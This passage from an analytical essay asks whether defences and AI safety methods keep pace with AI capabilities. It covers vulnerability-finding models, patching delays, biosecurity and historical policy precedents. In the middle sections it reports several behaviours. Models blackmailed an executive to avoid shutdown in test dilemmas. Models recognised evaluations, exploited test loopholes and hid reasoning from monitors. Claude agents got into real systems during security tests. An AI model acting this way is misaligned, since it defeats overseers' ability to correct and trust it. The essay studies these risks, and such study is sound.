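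VulnCheck's argument is weaker when it takes the rise in duplicates, from 2 to 1,670 in two months, as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws first. In Anthropic's ledger, a duplicate is a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The rise makes the scan look less productive, but doesn't show that anyone else had found the flaws.

VulnCheck also identified 442 published flaws that Anthropic had found, and knew of attackers exploiting only two of them. It concludes that the danger was exaggerated. But the number would also be low if defenders had fixed the flaws before attackers got a comparable model, as Anthropic hoped. Neither company is neutral, because VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities and Anthropic sells the model that finds them.

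### How long the head start lasted

The head start lasted about five months. Around the beginning of September, the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai) released GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts in one test, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with capabilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

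Earlier open-weight models had lagged closed ones by a similar amount. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares the two on simulated attacks and shorter security tasks. It puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a similar lag, with an open model from June 2026 about as good at these tasks as a closed one from February (CAISI (2026)). This is far shorter than the adaptation buffer of two years and four months in the earlier price example, which assumed that attackers had to wait for the original capability to get cheaper. A rival can end that wait by giving away a similar model.

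Five months is barely enough time to find and fix a flaw, even when every step happens on schedule. Willis (2025), of Google's Project Zero, describes a policy that allows 90 days for a patch and another 30 for users to install it. That leaves about one month to find, check and report the flaw. By early November, two months after the release of GLM-5.3, roughly 28,000 of Anthropic's candidate flaws had not yet gone to an outside reviewer or a maintainer. Many of these may be false alarms, but an attacker with a similar model could find the real ones.

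There is little public evidence so far that attackers have done this with GLM-5.3. Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it by 6 October. This is mildly reassuring, although victims often can't tell which software an attacker used. Attackers do use AI once a flaw is public. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 campaign in which somebody used hundreds of AI agents to exploit recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut's print-management software. The attacker broke into the first real system in under four hours and compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries.

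Z.ai objects to staged access itself. According to Baptista and Chen, it argued that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, and that a few companies shouldn't control them. This is a fair criticism of a programme that began with about 50 organisations, since giving Microsoft a better scanner doesn't make a small hospital's software safer. But open release gives attackers the tool on the same day as defenders, and small teams are usually the slowest to install fixes. Wider access for vetted users seems better for these teams, if the vetting is quick and doesn't require a legal department.

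As these models spread, it also makes sense to keep flaws secret for less time. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time before publication from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027, because different people using models increasingly find the same flaws. If an attacker has a 5% chance of finding a given flaw each month, the chance over 90 days is about 14%. If the monthly chance is 20%, the chance is about 49% over 90 days and 20% over 30.

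A shorter deadline reduces the risk only if it gets maintainers to fix flaws faster. If they still need 90 days, publishing on day 30 exposes the flaw to attackers while users have no patch. Anthropic says it will include a suggested patch with its reports where it can, agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many reports, and make exceptions for software that is hard to update. Many maintainers haven't replied to the existing reports, so these measures may matter more than the deadline.

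### When both sides have the same AI

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested attack and defence with the same model and no handover between people. They ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each between two teams of AI agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4. The teams had identical, deliberately flawed computers. On each team, one agent tried to repair the team's own computer while the other tried to break into the opponent's. A team lost points if its computer stopped providing its normal services.

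| What counts as success | Share of 46 attempts |
|---|---|
| Attacker gets into the other computer | 28.3% |
| Defender fixes at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defender also keeps all services running | 23.9% |
| Defender also suffers no break-in | 15.2% |

Defenders did significantly better than attackers only when fixing one flaw counted as a successful defense. Under the two stricter definitions of success, attackers had the higher success rate, but the differences were too small to rule out chance. Twelve matches were draws. Of the 11 wins, only three came from capturing a file that proved a break-in, and the other eight went to the team that kept its services running better.

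The experiment is good evidence that a quick repair can do damage, which is why real maintainers test patches before releasing them. But it is weak evidence about whether attackers or defenders benefit first in practice, because the defending agent had full control of its computer and could install its own fix at once. The matches left out reporting the flaw, waiting for a maintainer and persuading users to update. The model was also much weaker than Mythos Preview, and the lead researchers work for the company that makes the tool they tested.

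Cosandal and colleagues put some of the missing delays into a mathematical model. Programmers create new flaws at a rate *γ*. Defenders discover each flaw at a rate *δ*, after which it joins a queue for patching, and maintainers can patch at a rate *μ*. Meanwhile, each attacker working on a flaw attracts others at a rate *λ*, for example by sharing it, and uses the flaw once and leaves at a rate *θ*. The expected number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if

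*λ* − *θ* < *δ* and *λ* − *θ* < *μ* − *γ*

Attackers must therefore multiply more slowly than defenders discover flaws, and more slowly than the spare patching capacity, *μ* − *γ*. Spare capacity matters because flaws queue for repair. If maintainers can patch one flaw a month and receive 0.8 a month on average, each patch takes a month of work, but the average flaw is repaired five months after discovery.

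The table applies Cosandal and colleagues' formula to their example and to some variations of it. They calculated the first and last rows themselves.

| Change | Growth in attackers | Discovery rate | Spare patching capacity | Expected exploits per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| Defenders find flaws twice as fast | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 16 |
| Maintainers patch twice as fast | 0.15 | 0.25 | 1.20 | 5 |
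| Both of these | 0.15 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.9 |
| Both, and attackers gather twice as fast | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | unlimited |

Glasswing mainly sped up discovery, but faster patching does much more good here because patching is already the bigger bottleneck.

The last row is the most striking because it seems to show that an equal improvement on both sides can ruin the defence. "Unlimited" means that a few flaws stay open so long, and attract so many attackers, that they push the average up without bound, not that every flaw leads to endless attacks. In reality, there are only so many computers to attack. In a second version of the model, attackers gradually lose interest in a flaw, and the expected number is always finite.

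The result also depends on which activities speed up. In the last row, attackers gather twice as fast, but each takes as long as before to finish and leave. If they also finish twice as fast, the expected number of exploits is about 7, below the original 34. If programmers create flaws twice as fast too, the number returns to 34, because every rate has doubled and the same events happen in half the time. The model therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that defenders should worry most if AI increases the number of attackers faster than it speeds up the slowest part of the defence.

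The model is too optimistic about discovery in one respect, because it assumes a steady flow of flaws when a new AI can uncover years of old ones at once. Suppose maintainers can fix 100 flaws a month, programmers create 80 a month, and a scan finds 2,000 old ones. Maintainers could then fix only 20 of the old flaws a month, and clearing the backlog would take more than eight years. If they could fix 200 flaws a month in total, it would take about 17 months. Paying for more maintainers, or for AI that they trust to test patches, could therefore improve security more than another scan would.

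### A known weakness without an installed fix

Writing the patch was the slow step in fixing PHP2Shell, a set of PHP flaws that became public in October. A 30-day deadline would have expired in early September, more than six weeks before the fix was ready. Keeping the flaws secret gave programmers those extra weeks, but it also left more time for the details to leak.

Some website owners, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, protected themselves without a patch by temporarily limiting access to their sites, as Irei recounts. This defence also keeps out ordinary visitors, but an organisation can put it in place in hours without waiting for anyone else. A small shop that pays somebody else to run its website may not even learn that it needs to limit access.

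Replacing a weak method of encryption takes far longer than patching a program. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) says that cryptographic weaknesses found using the companies' models pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies had told the US government about the findings and restricted access to them. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

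This secrecy has the same limit as Glasswing's head start. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser wrote in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research.

Even when a good replacement exists, organisations have to find every place where they use the old method. It may be built into payment cards, medical devices and satellites, and two systems that work together can't switch unless both support the new one. Another joint statement on Anthropic's *Security* page, dated 2 December, is about one large replacement, the move to quantum-resistant encryption.

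With encryption, unlike PHP, an attacker can also copy scrambled messages today and read them once somebody breaks the method. Suppose a hospital needs ten years to replace its encryption, and the records it sends in the last of those years must stay private for 20 more. The old method then has to remain unbroken for 30 years. A weakness that is no immediate threat can therefore already be harmful if organisations keep using the old method.

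### Defences against disease

Biological defences involve even more steps, and the slowest ones have little to do with computers. People can screen orders for dangerous genetic material before an outbreak, detect an outbreak early, and develop a vaccine afterwards.

Screening is the quickest of these to run, but getting every supplier in every country to do it takes time, because screening costs money and a supplier that skips it has an advantage. Even if a law covers most of the market, a determined buyer can still go to a supplier it doesn't cover.

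Detection depends on routine work such as testing wastewater and patients, which governments have to pay for even in years without an outbreak. Early detection is valuable because infections can grow exponentially. If cases double every week and nobody changes their behaviour, an outbreak grows about 20,000-fold in 100 days. If it were detected three weeks earlier, a response of the same speed would start with an eighth as many cases.

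Vaccines take longer still. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators first authorised a thoroughly tested vaccine that December. This was extraordinarily fast and relied on years of earlier research. But at the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Health organisations and governments have since set a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat, but factories would still have to make billions of doses after that.

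If open models caught up with closed ones in biology as quickly as in computer security, AI assistance would spread within 4 to 7 months, sooner than even the Covid-19 vaccine arrived. However, AISI warns against applying its security results to other fields. A biological attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, as well as advice from a model. These requirements give defenders time that they don't have with software, but nobody knows how much, or how far AI will reduce the skill required.

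Defenders against biological attacks have a disadvantage too, because they can't patch people the way they patch software. A company that misses an attack can restore its files from a backup and install the fix, but a virus keeps spreading while scientists work on a vaccine. That makes early measures more valuable in biology than in software. These measures include screening, safeguards inside AI models and clean indoor air. Clean air systems have to be installed one building at a time, so a city that wants them in its schools before the next pandemic has to start before the first cases appear.

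## Do safety methods lag behind what AI can do?

Unlike a city installing clean air systems, AI developers can't always prepare a safeguard before the danger appears. When they can't, it matters how far the safeguard lags behind the danger and whether that gap is growing.

### Two kinds of lag

These are separate questions, and Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write each as an inequality. The first compares two lengths of time:

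*τ*capability < *τ*response

Here *τ*capability is the usual time between important changes to the AI systems in use, and *τ*response is the time people need to assess a change and put an adequate safeguard in place. The second compares two rates:

d*C*AI/d*t* > d*C*control/d*t*

*C*AI is AI systems' ability to do things that have serious consequences, and *C*control is people's ability to evaluate, monitor, limit and interrupt those systems. When this inequality holds, the gap between them is growing.

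Safeguards can lag behind new models without falling further behind over time. Suppose a company releases a new model every two months and then needs three months to test and safeguard each one. If several teams work in parallel, each model's safeguards arrive three months after its release, and the delay doesn't grow. If one team has to take the models in turn, the delay does grow, and after two years the company has released 12 models but finished testing and safeguarding only eight. The company could avoid the delay by holding each release until the work is done, or it could find that its old safeguards already cover the new model.

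Even if safety methods stay the same number of months behind, the lag can become more serious when AI progress speeds up. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a three-month lag means that the newest model can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as the last adequately safeguarded model could. If the length doubles every two months, the same lag means tasks about 2.8 times as long.

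Sienicki and Sienicki stress that capability and control have no common scale, so nobody can check the second inequality by subtracting one from the other. A growing gap between them may be safe for a while if the safeguards started with a wide margin, and a constant gap may have been unsafe all along. Looking at particular safeguards is more useful.

Cases of the first kind of lag are easy to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic reported three of the incidents in July after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, it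 noticed a batch that the search had missed, which contained the fourth incident, which had happened in January. Anthropic had built Mythos Preview in the meantime, so noticing the problem took longer than building a much more capable model. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

### How fast capabilities are growing

METR measures a model by how long a person would need to do the tasks it can complete. In METR's original results, that time doubled every four months. In November, METR added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

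The trend in task lengths is more certain than the lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every task length too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

AI is also speeding up the research that produces better AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast over the past year as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and adds that METR thinks AI probably accounts for most of the increase.

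Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Better models come from better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers need to work four to nine times as fast. Good ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra roughly guesses ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

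METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives more direct evidence. Participants were randomly assigned one of two Claude models and had eight hours of their own working time to make a training script run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a small pilot on a single task, and its result was easier to measure than the results of most research.

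AI seems to do much less well on real work than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the forecast task lengths are 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. If he is right, safety researchers have more time than the benchmarks suggest, at least for dangers that require an AI to work reliably for weeks. His findings are less reassuring about attacks that someone can retry until one succeeds.

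The weakest results in METR's update are particularly bad news for safety. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and that its staff judged none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks need judgement, and designing tests is part of safety work. AI may therefore be speeding up capability research, where a computer can often check the answer, more than safety research.

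### Tests that models can recognise

Before releasing a model, developers test it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped produce, concluded that reliable testing has become harder (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass and then misbehave when customers use it.

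Tests also run out of difficult questions. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR finds the abilities most relevant to AI research increasingly hard to measure. METR can add longer tasks, but it must then time people doing them, and timing even one person on a three-month task is expensive.

Developers can also catch bad behaviour by reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but this method is getting weaker. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Even without a common scale, we can see that this safeguard is falling further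 behind capability, because it got worse while capability improved.

### Training that carries over, and training that doesn't

Alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend, has a better record. In 2025, Anthropic put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent reading a company's emails learns that the executive about to shut it down is having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4, blackmailed him.

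In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to safety training lagging behind how people used the models. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, which had been enough when people only chatted with the models. By 2025 people were also giving models tools and letting them act.

The researchers then tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas.

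| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Good advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last row is the most encouraging. The advice contained no AI agents in trouble, yet it matched the effect of a dataset 28 times larger that closely resembled the test. It also did best on a broader audit of bad behaviour. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its "constitution", Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable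 AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Training directly on the test was less successful than the table suggests. It reduced misbehavior on similar dilemmas but not in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5 did. Such training may hide the problem from developers without fixing it.

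Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow settings. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found a few methods that generalize and others that don't. But they worked mostly with older models and say they have no systematic evidence about larger ones. Lindsey's team investigates the newest models, so his more pessimistic view probably describes the current situation better.

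Current models may still behave fairly well overall. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, originally written for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. This suggests that the lag in safety methods has so far been tolerable.

### How much researchers understand

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model, which could reveal dangerous intentions that don't show in its answers or written reasoning. But Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

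Hilton was responding to an essay by Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire, who thinks that models may be easier to understand than researchers assumed. Cammarata went back to Inception v1, an early image-recognition model with a neuron that responds to both cars and cats. Such neurons had seemed to show that models were hopelessly complex, but he argues that this one detects a V shape that cars and cats share. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch.

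Two leading interpretability teams have meanwhile become less ambitious. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al.) explains that Google DeepMind's team turned during 2025 from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to working on problems where it can measure progress. Lindsey says that Anthropic's team has made a similar change and now focuses on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. These changes should help with today's models, which have already carried out real cyberattacks and tried to hide forbidden actions. But if future models are safe only if people understand them thoroughly, the changes will also have delayed the most important work.

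### A small share of the effort

Fist and colleagues' estimate of roughly $100 million a year is the best available total for technical safety research, but it is probably too low. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of a survey of the field, estimates that 100 to 200 people work full-time on reverse-engineering models. If each person costs $500,000 a year including computing power (an invented figure), that speciality alone would account for between half and all of the $100 million.

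Low spending on safety research doesn't prove that the research is falling behind, since making a system safe may cost less than building it, as a car's brakes cost less than its engine. Some safety research may also be limited less by money than by a lack of good ideas or of models capable enough to study.

### Does safety have to follow capability?

Many developers believe safety methods lag behind what AI can do. They say researchers need powerful models both to discover how such models fail and to help with safety research.

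The history of Claude 4 supports the first claim. Researchers had worried for years that an AI might resist being shut down, but they couldn't test a cure on a model that was unable to plan and act. Once the behaviour had appeared, though, they didn't need a stronger model to test cures. Kutasov and colleagues published in May 2026 but did most of their experiments on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, both from 2025. They could have found the same methods if Anthropic had stopped building more capable models then. Cammarata's example comes from a much older model, so researchers can still learn even from models that old.

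The best evidence for the second claim comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They had Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery, one at a time. Claude read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a smaller model for about half an hour and tried again. It reduced all ten failures while largely preserving the smaller model's abilities, and the best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, did worse, and starting Claude off with their ideas didn't help it.

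Eight hours is very little time for a person to invent a training method, so the comparison favours the machine. Chen and colleagues also chose failures that public benchmarks already measure. They warn that an automated researcher could be dangerous on problems where people can't tell good answers from bad ones, because its errors would go unnoticed. Those may be the problems that matter most for highly capable AI. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) argues that automating this work is increasingly important if safety research is to keep pace, but it too calls the success of alignment research very hard to measure.

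How much AI's help with research favours safety depends on how much of the work a computer can check. Suppose a new capability and its safety method each need four years of human research, so they would arrive together. AI then speeds up the checkable part of both tenfold and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Invented case | Checkable share | Time with AI's help | With unlimited help |
|---|---|---|---|
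| Capability | 90% | 0.8 years | 0.4 years |
| Safety method | 50% | 2.2 years | 2.0 years |

The safety method arrives almost two years sooner than it would have without AI, as supporters of speed would expect. But it now arrives more than 17 months after the capability, whereas without AI the two would have arrived together. Even better assistants would widen this gap slightly. If the checkable share were 90% for both, they would arrive together after about nine months, and the case for speed would be strong.

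In the first case, pausing capabilities work for about a year and a half would close the gap, as long as safety researchers could still use the AI assistants they already had. This is close to Bostrom's advice to move quickly and then pause. The pause would fail if the models were already too dangerous to use as assistants. It would also fail if nobody could develop the safety method without studying the capability itself, in which case researchers would have to build the more capable model under tight restrictions before anyone released it.

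Some people think far more time is needed. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher call for a worldwide halt until researchers can justify confidence that it is safe to continue, which they say could take decades. Researchers would have plenty to study for the first few years because so much about existing models is still unexplained, but it is much harder to say whether they would still be making progress in the twentieth year.

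### Promises to stop

Several companies have promised to put safety first in what they call frontier safety frameworks. Typically, a company names a dangerous ability, tests each new model for it, and says which safeguards it will add before releasing a model that has it. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Most of these promises are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of them into law.

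Safety tests have sometimes affected what companies do. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Less reliable tests should make a company more careful if it has to rule a danger out, but they will make it less careful if it acts only when a test finds a danger.

In its first safety policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised safeguards at release and said it would pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause even if other developers did not, and said it would instead publish safety goals and regular risk reports. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would determine how fast AI advanced, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research.

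This argument has some merit. If Anthropic's nearest rival were three months behind, a pause by Anthropic alone would delay the next dangerous capability by three months at most. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise, and a promise to stop is worth little if a company withdraws it once stopping becomes expensive. A pause by one leading company might also have persuaded governments that the danger was real.

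In November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February decision and accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week (*AISN #86*, 2026). The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster, so they can't all have wanted Anthropic to pause.

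Anthropic's policy still contains thresholds, including one in the July 2026 version for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company meets this threshold when its models improve, or seem about to improve, twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment, reads the assessment as evidence that Anthropic has already met it. A range of 1.3 to 3 is consistent with either view. Anthropic decides which view to act on, but a regulator would decide under the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo propose.

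### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders examine them more closely. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). All four publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

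These arrangements could shorten the response time, *τ*response. Anthropic found its fourth security incident only because it was gathering transcripts for METR. An evaluator who can search the records directly may not have to wait seven months. Evaluators can also see the models that a company uses internally before it sells them, which matters more as those models take over the company's research.

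However, outsiders have to take much of the result on trust. METR, which began assessing Anthropic's research speed before the October announcement, reports that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. That worry is reasonable, since details about how AI accelerates research could help them do so. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say which of them depended on redacted evidence.

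Unlike these evaluators, bank examiners also work for a government that can order a bank to change what it is doing. METR can publish a warning, but Anthropic and OpenAI still decide whether to train and release the next model.

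## Can policy change the order, or only soften the gap?

Governments have forced companies to give up harmful products, and in 1974 biologists paused some of their own experiments. A few of these efforts brought in a safeguard or a substitute years before the market would have, under conditions that AI only partly meets. Governments have also tried to help people through the gap between a technology's harms and its benefits, with mixed results.

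### Refrigerants and leaded petrol

In 1921 the American chemist Thomas Midgley found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. A few years later he developed Freon, a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) that made refrigerators safer because it was neither flammable nor poisonous. Governments later spent decades phasing out both products. Gans cites them as cases in which governments forced a switch to substitutes that cost more at the time. He adds that regulation encouraged research into the substitutes before it encouraged their adoption.

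CFCs are an example. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978. But DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, scaled back its search for substitutes around 1980, when further rules looked unlikely. After British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, DuPont resumed the work and said it could have substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

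In 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They tightened the deadline as substitutes improved, and rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996. The world has phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals the treaty covers. UN scientific advisers expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040. The harm still came first, because people had used CFCs for half a century, but the treaty brought substitutes into use sooner and shortened the gap.

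Under the treaty, members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and rich members paid for poorer ones to switch. Cheating can be detected by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. But some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments had to agree in 2016 to cut those too.

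Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, and several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning the next year. Sales stopped in 1925, then resumed after a government committee found no good grounds for a ban. The United States began phasing out lead only in the 1970s and finished, for cars, in 1996. The average American's blood lead level fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

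Engineers knew from the start that ethanol also prevented knocking, so a substitute was available. But ordinary drivers and their children couldn't see the harm. A child who loses a few points of intelligence looks like any other child, and for decades the lead industry paid for much of the research. The powerful car industry later helped the phase-out for an unrelated reason. It wanted unleaded petrol because lead ruined the catalytic converters it needed to meet new pollution limits.

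### Buying the alternative

Subsidies for solar power took the opposite approach, making a clean alternative cheap without first banning the dirty one. Sandbrink et al. use low-emission technologies as their example of how managing the timing of technologies can reduce harm. Solar panels cost around $100 per watt in today's money in the mid-1970s and less than 40 cents by 2019. Japan subsidised rooftop panels in the 1990s, Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity from 2000, and Chinese manufacturers expanded to supply the demand.

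The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20% each time the total number ever made has doubled. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price by 89%. Governments paid for many of the early doublings, when few customers would have bought panels without help. This is good evidence that public money can make a substitute arrive sooner, but the process took about four decades, while the world kept burning enormous amounts of coal and oil.

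A purchase commitment is a narrower tool. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to top up the price of a vaccine against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in children, if manufacturers would supply poor countries cheaply for years afterwards. Deliveries under the scheme began in 2010. Vaccination rates in poor countries then caught up with the rest of the world about five years faster than they did for the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. The comparison is rough because the two vaccines differed in other ways. The pneumococcal vaccine was already on sale in rich countries, so the money sped up production and delivery more than invention.

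In 2020, governments ordered hundreds of millions of doses of Covid-19 vaccines before the trials had finished, so manufacturers could build up production during the trials instead of afterwards. Some of the money went on vaccines that failed, but saving months in a pandemic was worth the expense.

Purchase commitments work when the buyer can describe the product and test whether it works. A government could write such a contract for germ-killing lamps or for repairs to a list of neglected software. It couldn't yet write one for a method that makes a highly capable AI system safe, because nobody knows how to test for that reliably.

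### The DNA pause of 1974–75

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared, for instance, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. Scientists largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the next few years as the fears faded.

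This is the closest precedent for the AI pause that some people want. The scientists stopped before anyone had come to harm, used the time to agree on safeguards, and then carried on. One safeguard was a strain of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, which took until 1976 to develop. The pause can't have delayed the benefits by much, because human insulin made with the new methods was on sale by 1983.

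Several things made the pause easy. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public grants, and nobody was yet selling a product. The pause also had an end in sight, because Berg's group had called for a conference early the next year. But the good outcome is weak evidence of how much danger the pause averted, since the experiments may never have been very dangerous. The pause also didn't stop the people most likely to do harm. The Soviet Union, which had signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, was secretly expanding its weapons programme and wanted to use the same methods.

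### Which of these conditions does AI meet?

| Case | Few producers | Ready substitute or safeguard | Visible harm | Enforceable rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | yes | within a few years, once rules created a market | yes, from 1985 | yes, backed by trade limits |
| Leaded petrol | few makers of the additive | yes, from the start | hidden for decades | yes, country by country |
| Solar power | no | only after decades of subsidy | slow to appear | few limits on fossil fuels |
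| DNA experiments | yes | weakened bacteria, within two years | only suspected | yes, through research grants |
| Vaccine purchases | yes | existing or in trials | yes | yes, by contract |
| Most capable AI models | yes, but others follow within months | only for some narrow uses | clear for cyberattacks, unclear for jobs | possible for training, not for copies |

AI does best on the number of producers, because few companies can train a leading model. Those companies rely on chips made with machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. Governments could use that dependence as leverage, much as the Montreal Protocol used trade limits. But this would help only until someone released a comparable model for anyone to download, which in computer security now takes only months.

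For policy, AI's biggest disadvantage is that it has few safer substitutes. Manufacturers could replace CFCs and still make refrigerators that cooled just as well, but much of the capability that makes AI dangerous is also what customers pay for. A model that can't find security flaws, for example, is no use to people who want to fix them. Narrow tools, such as protein models, can replace general ones for only some jobs.

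The historical cases therefore support some AI policies much more than others. Buying defences in advance has a good record and doesn't require rivals to cooperate. A short pause on a particular kind of training, with a safeguard already in development, has one encouraging precedent. None of the cases offers much support for a long halt to a general-purpose technology that businesses already use every day.

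### Too early to know, too late to change

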